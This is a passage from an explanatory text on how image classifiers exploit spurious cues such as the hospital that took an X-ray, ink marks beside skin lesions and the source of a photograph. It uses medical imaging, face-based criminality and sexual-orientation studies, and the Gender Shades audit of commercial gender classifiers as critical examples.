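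Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried adapting their classifier to new sources by training it further on 80 pictures of each disease from them. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but heatmaps did not show whether it had learned signs of disease or just cues specific to the new sources.

### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

Another way to investigate shortcuts is to train a classifier to predict something the image can't plausibly show. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks made these predictions with surprising accuracy. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* says the researchers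 used over 25,000 X-rays, and quotes their conclusion that the models had found no "hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knees.

The networks relied on other differences between the pictures, such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic, and the researchers didn't attribute the results to chance. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Eating habits vary from place to place, so anything that identifies the clinic also helps predict whether its patients eat refried beans. Age and sex probably help too, since both affect the knee and how much beer people drink.

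The researchers then tried to remove these cues, with little success. Hill said that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. That fits the finding by Zech and colleagues that the hospital could be identified from most regions of an image.

The bean result is a useful example because it is too implausible to be mistaken for a medical discovery. If the same networks had predicted future knee pain equally well, doctors might have concluded that the networks had found an early sign of disease, when they could have been using the same clinic and equipment cues. Hill said that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to look for new patterns in medicine.

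An external test would catch some of these mistakes. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025) describes a classifier, trained on pictures from the same collection, that predicts whether a patient's osteoarthritis will get worse. Its AUC was 0.808 on held-out pictures from the collection and 0.709 on 274 cases from an outside hospital. It still did much better than guessing on the outside cases, so it had learned something that applied to other patients.

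### Ink and rulers in skin photographs

The skin cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks used a cue that people could easily see and remove. A research team at Heidelberg University therefore photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them malignant, both with and without ink on the surrounding skin. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which used these photographs for its own tests, explains that the ink's effect can be measured directly because each pair shows the same lesion.

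*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports earlier work on such markings. A classifier meant to distinguish moles from melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there was ink beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it classified correctly, fell significantly. This could lead to unnecessary operations.

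The Heidelberg group also studied rulers, which doctors lay beside a lesion to record its size. Doctors are probably more likely to measure a lesion that worries them, so a classifier can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. The group found no significant difference between the effects of real rulers and rulers pasted into the picture. Researchers can therefore run tests by adding rulers to existing photographs instead of calling patients back.

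Ink is a more useful cue in some archives than in others. *Global Saliency* (2019) counted ink in 12,563 photographs of skin lesions and found it in 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the moles. A program that answered "melanoma" whenever it found ink would separate the two with an AUC of only 0.55. In this archive, ink marks the site of a biopsy, and laboratories had confirmed all the diagnoses, so doctors had evidently marked many harmless moles too. The cue was stronger for actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, which had ink in 76% of pictures. Ink alone would separate those patches from moles with an AUC of 0.64.

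The melanoma study kept photographs with ink marks. Its classifier separated early melanomas from invasive ones, and because both kinds needed surgery, the researchers thought ink was less of a problem. They acknowledged that doctors might still outline the worse-looking melanomas more often. Most of their patients had fair skin, which is a gap in the sample rather than a spurious cue.

### A brain's outline as a sign of Alzheimer's

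When preparing the images makes a real sign of disease easier to use, it can be hard to decide whether that cue is spurious. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, using brain scans from a widely used collection, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. They compared 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease with 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex, and never divided one person's scans between the training and test sets.

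Researchers often begin with skull-stripping, in which a program removes everything outside the brain from the scan. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks with and without this step, and also on scans in which a brightness threshold had turned every point either black or white. Thresholding removes the subtle contrast between grey and white matter, which changes in Alzheimer's disease.

| Scans | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
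|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on the original scans by about ten percentage points. On skull-stripped scans, removing the greys made little difference to accuracy. At the low threshold, these scans show little except the size and shape of the brain, yet the networks correctly classified about 78% of them. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the brain's outer edge, where skull-stripping creates a sharp boundary.

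Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but the evidence is weaker than in the pneumonia study. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already measure shrinkage to help diagnose it, so a network that uses the brain's size and shape may be using a real sign that would work at other hospitals too. The sign would be spurious if the skull-stripping program made different mistakes on shrunken brains and the network learned those mistakes, because another program might not make them. To distinguish these possibilities, it would help to run the same networks on scans stripped by a different program, or on scans from another collection, which the study did not use. The experiment does show that high accuracy is no evidence that a network has learned the subtle changes in grey and white matter.

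### External tests in research and in products

*Mask of Truth* (2025) looked for such cues by testing networks on medical pictures with parts covered up. A network that still works when the relevant organ is hidden must be using something else, and the test found strong evidence of such shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores showed no sign of them for glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. According to the study, a network may also use the right part of a picture in the wrong way, and neither covering parts of the picture nor a heatmap would necessarily reveal this.

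*RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that edits chest X-rays so that researchers can test whether a classifier responds to the change. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) is a set of tools for finding shortcuts in the numbers that a network computes from medical images. It is partly meant for large pretrained models, whose shortcuts can carry over into many uses. Both tools make it easier to investigate a suspicious score, but someone still has to test the classifier on images from other hospitals.

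Some researchers publish before testing their classifier on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Deep learning can be used for accurate classification of hand osteoarthritis*, Gordon, Magnéli and colleagues reported in 2026 that their network could accurately classify the disease on hand X-rays, and listed external testing as work still to do. Publishing first is sensible, provided nobody treats the initial score as a forecast of accuracy at other hospitals.

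It is unclear whether companies routinely test their medical image products in this way. Studies of research classifiers can't settle that, and an answer would require a survey of approved products and how they were tested. RoentMod's developers say poor results on unfamiliar data are one reason hospitals have been slow to adopt programs that read chest X-rays.

A hospital considering such a product should also ask the company for a separate score from each outside hospital where it was tested, along with the number of patients who had the disease. A test that combines X-rays from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates can produce a higher AUC than a test at any one of them. The Mount Sinai classifier's separate AUCs were 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana.

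## Face photographs used to predict crime, orientation and personality

An X-ray contains traces of the hospital that took it, and a portrait contains traces of the camera, the occasion and the sitter's choices about clothes, make-up and expression. A classifier trained to predict character from portraits can use any of these, as Faception's software may have done with poker players. Unlike Faception, academic researchers usually describe their photographs, so readers can check where the pictures came from, what else differed between the classes, and which of those differences the researchers controlled for.

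### Identity photographs of criminals

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, answer objections to their claim that a neural network could distinguish criminals from other men by their faces with 89.51% accuracy. They had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. The 730 photographs of criminals all came from the police, who had published 330 of them in notices about wanted suspects. A city police department supplied the rest. A program gathered the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the internet.

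The network did much better than a program that always answered "non-criminal", which would have been right 61% of the time. The network's AUC was 0.954. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The researchers repeatedly trained the network on nine tenths of the collection and tested it on the remaining tenth.

They cropped each picture to the face, removed the colour, evened out the brightness and reduced the noise left by image compression. They then added random noise to hide any remaining traces of particular cameras. When the noise was strong enough to see, the network's accuracy fell to 76.9%. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth scored between 79% and 84% without the noise and between 77% and 79% with it. Camera traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However,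 smiles could still have affected it, because smiling moves the corners of the mouth and the noise does not hide this.

Wu and Zhang also gave the same faces random labels, and average accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that their classifiers had not overfitted, or learned accidental details of the training pictures. It is weaker evidence than they thought, because random labels have nothing to do with the faces, so even a classifier that had memorised its training pictures would get only about half of the held-out ones right. Random labelling also breaks the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so this test can't show whether the original classifiers relied on the source.

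### Frowns, smiles and convictions

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, suggests that the classifiers were detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang had found that, on average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and eyes slightly closer together than the non-criminals. Smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, so the first two differences could be explained by the non-criminals smiling more.

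The sources of the photographs make it plausible that Wu and Zhang's classifier detected facial expression rather than criminality. People choose pictures for a professional website to make a good impression, but nobody chooses a picture for a wanted notice that way. The case study also describes the composite criminal faces as appearing to frown and the composite non-criminal faces as appearing to smile. It had only six individual photographs to examine, and smiling doesn't obviously explain the difference in the distance between the eyes, but expression is a serious alternative explanation even if it doesn't account for every measurement.

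They also pointed out that the labels recorded convictions. If courts are more likely to convict unattractive people, as research on American juries suggests, a classifier could learn which faces judges distrust. It might then predict convictions at other courts without identifying who had committed a crime.

Technology researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, with Alexander Todorov, the psychologist who commented on Faception, had criticised the study in an earlier essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they recall that the essay placed such work in the long history of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces.

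In their reply, Wu and Zhang pointed out that cropping had removed the white collars visible in some sample portraits before the classifiers used the pictures. They said they had controlled for smiles and sadness, though not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites, only faces that seemed "somewhat more relaxed". By reporting this, Wu and Zhang conceded much of the objection, because a man can look relaxed in one photograph and tense in the next.

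Wu and Zhang also stressed that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity photographs, not mugshots, and that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. The two groups of pictures were therefore more alike than critics may have assumed, but they still came from different occasions. Wu and Zhang had no information on the men's social class and expected accuracy to fall if they could control for it. They called their use of court convictions as the correct labels "a serious oversight". They opposed any practical use of the classifiers, and calculated from China's low crime rate that only about 4% of the men flagged would be criminals.

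The best remaining argument for their result is that four kinds of classifier succeeded on men of the same ethnicity, some using only the positions of facial points. But all four were trained on photographs from the same sources, so they may all have relied on a difference between those sources.

### When the source matches the label

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness in a study by Hashemi and Hall, who had reported 97% accuracy. All the criminals' pictures came from one American collection of mugshots, and all the non-criminals' pictures came from five other collections. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of camera, while the other pictures showed live people photographed with various cameras. The two sets were also in different file formats, and only the non-criminals' pictures had started out in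 colour.

Any one of these differences could identify the class perfectly. The labels were also doubtful, because American police take mugshots on arrest, whether or not a court later convicts the person. The journal paper has since been retracted, but McGill University attributes the retraction to a failure to seek ethics approval.

To show how little such a score proves, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 pictures from a standard collection of faces. It used only the directions of edges in small patches of each picture. It was 95.86% accurate on held-out pictures from the two collections. But it also labelled as criminal 63% of 689 pictures from a third collection, in which the researchers expected almost nobody to have a conviction.

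This doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the same cues. But if the source of each photograph always matches its label, a test can't show whether the network detects criminals or mugshots. Studies of human judgment can have the same fault. In one, people seemed able to pick out criminals, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others showed students on a campus. In a later study, both groups' pictures came from the same source, and people did only a little better than chance.

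Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the pictures for different labels come from entirely different sources. For anyone who still wants to test whether faces can predict criminality, they suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. Researchers could also crop two similar-looking people from the same group photograph, so that both pictures share the same camera, lighting and occasion. An independent organisation could keep the test pictures secret and limit the number of attempts, to stop researchers from adjusting a classifier until it happened to score well.

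They also argue that no such classifier could ever work. They imagine photographs of one person before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. His face does not change distinctively at any of these points, so there is no sensible moment to change the label to "criminal". The label also depends on the law, which differs between places and changes over time.

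This is a strong argument against the idea that criminality is visible in a face. It doesn't rule out predicting crime better than chance, which requires only a correlation. Men commit more crimes than women, for example, so a program that recognised only sex would beat chance on a mixed group.

### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

In their 2018 study of sexual orientation, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski avoided the most obvious of these faults by using photographs of gay and straight people from the same American dating website. Kosinski and Wang say in *Author Note* that they used more than 35,000 pictures, all of white people who described themselves as gay or straight. They ran each face through VGGFace, a pretrained model built to recognise the same person in different photographs, and trained a logistic regression on the numbers it produced.

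Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, lists the resulting AUCs along with those of human judges.

| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

An AUC of 0.81 means that in 81% of pairs of one gay and one straight man, the classifier rated the gay man as more likely to be gay. It does not mean that 81% of the men it called gay would be gay.

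Using five photographs of each person helps because averaging reduces the effect of an odd shadow or a passing expression in any one picture. Features that the pictures share then have more effect, including the shape of the face, but also the glasses someone always wears and the angle from which they like to take selfies. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the classifier relies on face shape in particular.

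The classifier scored higher than people, but it had learned from thousands of labelled photographs of the kind it was tested on, which is far more relevant practice than most people get. Its higher score shows that the photographs contain information that people miss or don't use, though that information isn't necessarily in the bone structure of the face.

In Wang and Kosinski's composite faces, the gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex orientation to unusual exposure to certain hormones before birth. The same hormones affect the shape of the face. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes their paper as claiming "strong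 support" for the theory. In their later note, Kosinski and Wang write that the findings do not prove the theory and that the study was not designed to investigate it.

### Make-up, glasses and the angle of a selfie

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the composites mainly showed differences in grooming and photography. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian, and the average gay man visibly wore glasses. To check these impressions, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation.

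The survey answers mostly matched the composite faces. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than same-sex-attracted men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely. Same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, which fits fashion better than prenatal hormones as an explanation. Straight men also had darker faces in the composites. Wang and Kosinski had suggested this might be due to testosterone, but in the survey, men attracted only to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors.

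The critics then tested how well the survey answers could replace the photographs. Suppose you have to say which of two women is a lesbian. If only one wears eyeshadow, you guess the other, and if both or neither do, you toss a coin. This rule was right 63% of the time. Its accuracy depends only on how common eyeshadow is in each group:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of straight women − share of lesbians)

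An accuracy of 63% therefore corresponds to a difference of about 26 percentage points. Six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70%. The classifier reached 71% from one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

The close match between 70% and 71% applies only to women. The critics gave no such figure for men, for whom the classifier scored higher, at 81%. They showed that grooming could support a score, but not that the classifier used it. Their survey respondents were also not the people in the photographs.

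Camera angle can produce differences in apparent face shape, which seem harder to explain by grooming. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspected that straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above. Nostrils were more prominent in the composites of straight men and lesbians, which supported this idea.

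The critics cite experiments by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who found that VGGFace's output contained information about pose and expression. The output was supposed to leave these out, because VGGFace had learned to recognise a person regardless of either. A classifier using the output could distinguish a happy face from a neutral one 92% of the time, and it found every right-facing head in a set of 576 pictures.

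### The authors' answer

Kosinski and Wang agree that grooming differed, and had themselves noted that lesbians in the sample wore less eye make-up and that straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps. But they argue that grooming can't fully explain the classifier's accuracy. They had hidden the background, and heatmaps suggested that the classifier used the face. The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy above 70% for men and 60% for women. The classifier also did about equally well on a separate set of Facebook pictures.

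The outline result is the strongest of these arguments because an outline contains no eyeshadow or glasses, but its shape can still depend on the camera angle. The Facebook test shows that the cues were not specific to one dating site. However, people choose their Facebook pictures too, and someone who likes a particular angle probably uses it on both sites.

Kosinski and Wang also say the fit with prenatal hormone theory is perhaps the most important reason to think the classifier used real facial features. That argument is weak if camera angle would produce the same composites. It would also be circular to use the theory to support the classifier and then the classifier to support the theory.

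Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy holds whether the classifier uses a person's jaw or their glasses. Either way, if it can guess from a profile picture that someone is gay, it can endanger them in a country that punishes homosexuality. Kosinski and Wang add that people make many choices about their appearance unconsciously and would find them hard to hide. Someone scanning dating profiles would meet the same habits as in the training data, so grooming would be a reliable cue there. It becomes spurious when someone uses the classifier on passport photographs or treats its score as evidence about biology.

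Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more generally that such studies take an intrinsically social phenomenon out of its context. A single score for "looking gay" treats it as a fixed quantity, although it is partly something people signal to one another and it changes with fashion and place.

### Faces reduced to 25 squares

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Besides the VGGFace classifier, he trained one on the positions of 83 facial points and one on pictures blurred into five-by-five grids of coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or a jaw. The table gives AUCs for one photograph per person.

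| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped photograph, through VGGFace | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The squares were as informative as the detailed measurements of face shape, so the groups' pictures must have differed in overall colour or brightness. Leuner suggests that make-up, lighting, camera choice or image processing could explain this, though he doesn't rule out a biological difference in skin brightness. The result doesn't show that the other two classifiers relied on colour, and the one based on facial points used no colour information.

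Kosinski and Wang cite Leuner's study as a successful replication. It confirms that classifiers can predict orientation from dating photographs, but its detailed results differ from theirs. Their classifier did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. The outline of the face was among their most informative features, but in his study it was the least informative for women, and the eyes were the best predictor. If both classifiers had found the same biological difference, the same features should probably have mattered most, unless the mix of ethnic groups changed the pattern. Leuner adds that some of the straight women in his collection were transgender, which may have made the two groups of women easier to separate.

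Leuner's collection also had a fault that Wang and Kosinski's did not. All the straight people came from one dating site. That site had too few gay users, so he added photographs from a site for gay men and another for gay women. These supplied about 90% of the gay men's pictures he downloaded and 93% of the gay women's. If the final selection had the same proportions, a program that recognised only the website would have an AUC of about 0.95 for men and 0.96 for women. His classifiers scored much lower, so they can't have recognised the website reliably. But even slight differences between the sites' pictures could have raised their scores, and Leuner mentions that different sites may compress pictures differently.

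Leuner tried to test the critics' explanations with pairs of photographs that Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had taken of themselves, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle to match gay or straight stereotypes. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave the same answer for both pictures of each person. He calculated that this would happen by chance only once in 512 times, but that assumes each answer is independent and equally likely to be gay or straight. A classifier that usually called people straight would often give matching answers without recognising anything stable about them. Six photographs of three people are also too few to show that such changes never matter.

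He then selected photographs so that half the men in each group had facial hair and, in a separate test, so that half wore glasses. The AUC stayed at about 0.67 both times, so facial hair can't have been the main cue. The glasses test was less useful because 20% of both gay and straight men in the collection wore glasses, so glasses couldn't have helped tell the groups apart. Glasses were more common among gay women (20%) than straight women (4%), but too few straight women wore them for him to run the test.

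Finally, he found only weak links between orientation and head angle. The strongest correlation was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to one side. He had already excluded pictures taken from steep angles, and he tested each angle separately, so a classifier could still have gained from combining several small differences. These results make camera angle less likely to be the whole explanation, at least in his collection, but it could still be part of it.

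### Photographs taken under the same conditions

Controlling for one cue at a time leaves all the others uncontrolled. A better approach, as with the poker players, is to photograph everyone under the same conditions. A study of human judges suggests how much self-presentation matters. Scientific American reports that people guessed social class with about 57% accuracy from dating pictures and 51.5% from standardised ones, where random guessing would give 50%.

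Letting somebody else choose the picture may have a similar effect. In an early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from social media photographs, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say several studies found that people do no better than chance on standardised photographs, but Kosinski and Wang say people do about as well on them as on dating photographs. Either way, a classifier might find differences that people can't see.

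Kosinski has since studied political orientation. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face?* (2022) reports that in 2021 his method identified people's politics from their photographs with 68% accuracy, even after controlling for demographic factors. This control matters because age, sex and ethnicity are visible in a face and correlate with voting in the United States, so a classifier that only recognised older white men would do better than chance at finding conservatives. But controlling for demographics does not remove differences in how people choose to present themselves.

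His later work used standardised, expressionless photographs, and he reported a correlation of about 0.22 between predicted and actual political orientation. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in political orientation.

To compare this correlation of 0.22 with the accuracy figures, we can assume that the predictions and people's politics both follow bell curves, and count everyone on one side of the middle as liberal and everyone else as conservative. A classifier shown one liberal and one conservative would then identify them correctly about 60% of the time. This is lower than the earlier classifier's 68%, as we would expect if self-presentation had helped that classifier. But the two studies used different people and measures, so the eight-point gap doesn't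 show how much it helped.

This is the best evidence that some signal remains after the obvious cues are removed, and the bad criminality studies are not a reason to dismiss it. But the relationship is too weak for judging an individual. Even a standardised photograph shows a person's weight, suntan and eyebrows, which depend partly on how they live.

| Possible cue | A control that would remove it |
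|---|---|
| Camera, file format or website | Take all the photographs with the same equipment |
| Clothes and background | Use a plain background and crop to the face |
| Make-up, beard and glasses | Remove them, or compare people who match |
| Expression and camera angle | Fix the camera and ask for a neutral face |
| Age, sex, ethnicity and social class | Compare people who match on them |
| Weight, suntan and other effects of how people live | Compare people who match, or identical twins |

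If a classifier still worked with all these controls, the face itself would probably carry some information about the trait. That wouldn't mean the trait had shaped the face. Kosinski and Wang point out that a person's looks can also affect their personality, since good-looking people may become more outgoing because others treat them well.

### Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

The "Photo Big Five" study examined the careers of about 96,000 MBA graduates, using software to estimate their personality traits from their LinkedIn photographs. The big five traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires.

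People choose LinkedIn photographs to impress employers, so self-presentation is hard to separate from personality in them. A conscientious person may well take more trouble over the picture, and a tidy portrait would then be real evidence of conscientiousness. But a professional photographer can produce the same portrait for anyone who pays, and graduates with better jobs can more easily afford to hire one.

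Even if the scores predicted salaries well, they might not be measuring personality. Age, sex, ethnicity and attractiveness can all affect both a photograph and a person's pay. Recruiters also look at LinkedIn. If they prefer people who look conscientious, a program that detected the same look would predict who gets hired and promoted, even if those people were no more conscientious than anyone else. The convictions in Wu and Zhang's study have the same problem.

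A company that used the scores to choose employees could repeat the recruiters' prejudices and see the salaries as confirmation. To test whether the software detects personality, researchers would have to compare its scores with questionnaires or observed behaviour, using standardised photographs of the same graduates.

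## Narrow samples that leave out people and places

Telling men from women in photographs is a more reasonable task than spotting criminals, because sex affects the face. But a classifier trained on a narrow sample can do badly on people who were rare in that sample, even if it has learned real differences between men's and women's faces and relies on no spurious cue.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. They built their own set of test photographs because existing sets included too few women with dark skin.

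### Who was in the face collections

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection that researchers use to compare face recognition systems, consists of photos of celebrities. A 2014 estimate put it at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One system scored 97.35% on it, but its developers did not report separate scores by race or sex.

Some collections become narrow because software selects the pictures. The makers of MegaFace chose its million pictures with a face detector. If a detector tends to miss certain faces, those faces never enter the collection, so tests on the collection can't reveal the problem. The US government's IJB-A collection avoided this by not using a detector, and its makers wanted it to be geographically diverse. Even so, Buolamwini and Gebru classed 79.6% of its 500 public figures as lighter-skinned. In Adience, a collection for testing gender and age classifiers, the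 share was 86.2%.

| Collection | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A's 4.4% amounts to 22 women, so a single mistake would change their error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

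The last row is the new collection of official portraits of members of parliament. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had high proportions of women and their populations were mostly at opposite ends of the range of skin colours.

The researchers labelled skin with the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They preferred this to race because people of one race can have very different skin, and racial categories change from country to country. The scale is fairly coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as White. Three people labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so an error of one type usually wouldn't change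 a portrait's group.

The researchers assigned gender labels based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two labels because the programs did. The companies did not explain whether "female" referred to biological sex or gender identity.

### Three commercial programs

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

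| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of a program's answers of a given kind that were wrong. But they fit the overall rates best as the share of each group misclassified, and a later audit used that definition.)

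An error rate of about 35% on a question with two answers is very poor, since guessing would get half wrong. Chance can't explain it, because the collection has about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to keep the sampling error on IBM's 34.7% to roughly six points either way. These women made up about a fifth of the collection but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes.

Reporting results separately by sex and by skin type would have hidden much of this. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, and its error rate for lighter women was about five percentage points higher than for lighter men. If the effects of sex and skin type added up, it should have misclassified about 6% of darker women, but it misclassified nearly six times as many.

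### How an average hides the problem

Suppose 95% of the images in a test are of people whom a program classifies with 99% accuracy, and 5% are of people whom it classifies with 65% accuracy. Adding up the subgroups, as with the wolves and dogs, gives

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 65% = 97.3%

Someone who saw only the 97.3% would have no reason to suspect a problem. The same score also permits something even worse. If all the errors fell on the smaller group, its accuracy would be

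1 − 0.027 / 0.05 = 46%

The average also gives developers little reason to look for the problem. Raising the smaller group's accuracy from 65% to 84% would raise the average by only 0.95 points, the same gain as removing every remaining mistake in the larger group.

The commercial programs' overall error rates depend heavily on who is in the test. If each program's error rate for each group had stayed the same on IJB-A's mixture of people, the programs would have misclassified only about 2%, 3% and 5% of faces, instead of 6%, 10% and 12%. They might have done worse than that, because IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do.

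### Why the programs misclassified darker-skinned women

Buolamwini and Gebru did not know what pictures the programs had learned from, because the companies had not described them in their documentation. The collections they analysed were for testing, so similar gaps in the training pictures are only an inference. Other explanations are possible and need checking.

Wrong labels are the least likely explanation for the gap. A member of parliament's sex is rarely in doubt, so it was certainly not mislabelled for a third of the darker-skinned women. Mistakes in labelling skin type would put some people in the wrong group, which would probably make the gap look smaller.

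Poor photographs are a more serious possibility. Camera makers have often set exposure to suit lighter skin, so darker faces can lose detail. Skin type also nearly matched the source of the portraits, a weakness similar to the one in the studies of criminals' faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 96.9% of the Europeans, and darker-skinned people made up 86.2% of the Africans. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting.

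Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the 437 South African portraits separately. These had consistent lighting and poses, their resolution was comparable to that of the European portraits, and 91 of them showed lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and none of the lighter-skinned people. IBM's error rates were 33.1% for darker-skinned women and at most 5.7% for every other group.

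This is good evidence that differences between countries' portraits did not cause most of the gap, but it has limits. The South African group included only 27 lighter-skinned women, so even if a program made no mistakes on them, its true error rate for women like them could be as high as about 10%. A photographer who lights everyone the same way may also still expose some faces better than others.

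But underexposure alone should also cause errors on darker men, and Face++ made almost none. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training pictures. For example, a program that had learned to treat short hair as a sign of a man would make more mistakes in countries where many women have short hair. In that case, the narrow sample would also have produced a spurious cue.

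Part of the gap may also come from where each company set the threshold between "male" and "female". Shifting it, which the companies did not let users do, would have classified more women correctly but misclassified more men. Face++ made few enough mistakes on darker men that a few more would have been acceptable. But the same threshold worked far better for lighter women, so the programs must have been worse at separating darker women from men, or have given them scores closer to men's. IBM's program, the only one that reported confidence scores, gave scores near the maximum for lighter faces and lower ones for darker women.

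### What changed after the companies saw the results

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about seven months. A follow-up audit in August 2018 tested these versions on the same portraits. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

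Because the photographs had not changed, this is strong evidence that most of the original errors involved faces that could be classified. Poor lighting may have made the task harder, but better software could still do it.

The audit also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, two companies that were not in the original study. These programs misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. These results make it less likely that the improvement came only from general progress in the field. This isn't a proper comparison, though, because nobody had tested the two programs on the portraits in 2017.

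The results also don't show why the programs improved. A company could have added training pictures, moved its threshold, redesigned its network or done all three. The auditors had not given the companies the test collection, but its description was public by February 2018, and anyone could find official portraits of politicians online. A company that trained on similar portraits might have improved more on this test than on ordinary snapshots.

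### Matching identities is a different task

The programs in the study sorted faces into two classes, but people often cite the results as evidence about face recognition, which means identifying a person. A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and reports a match if their similarity is above a threshold. It can wrongly match two people or fail to match two pictures of one person, and neither error involves classifying a woman as a man.

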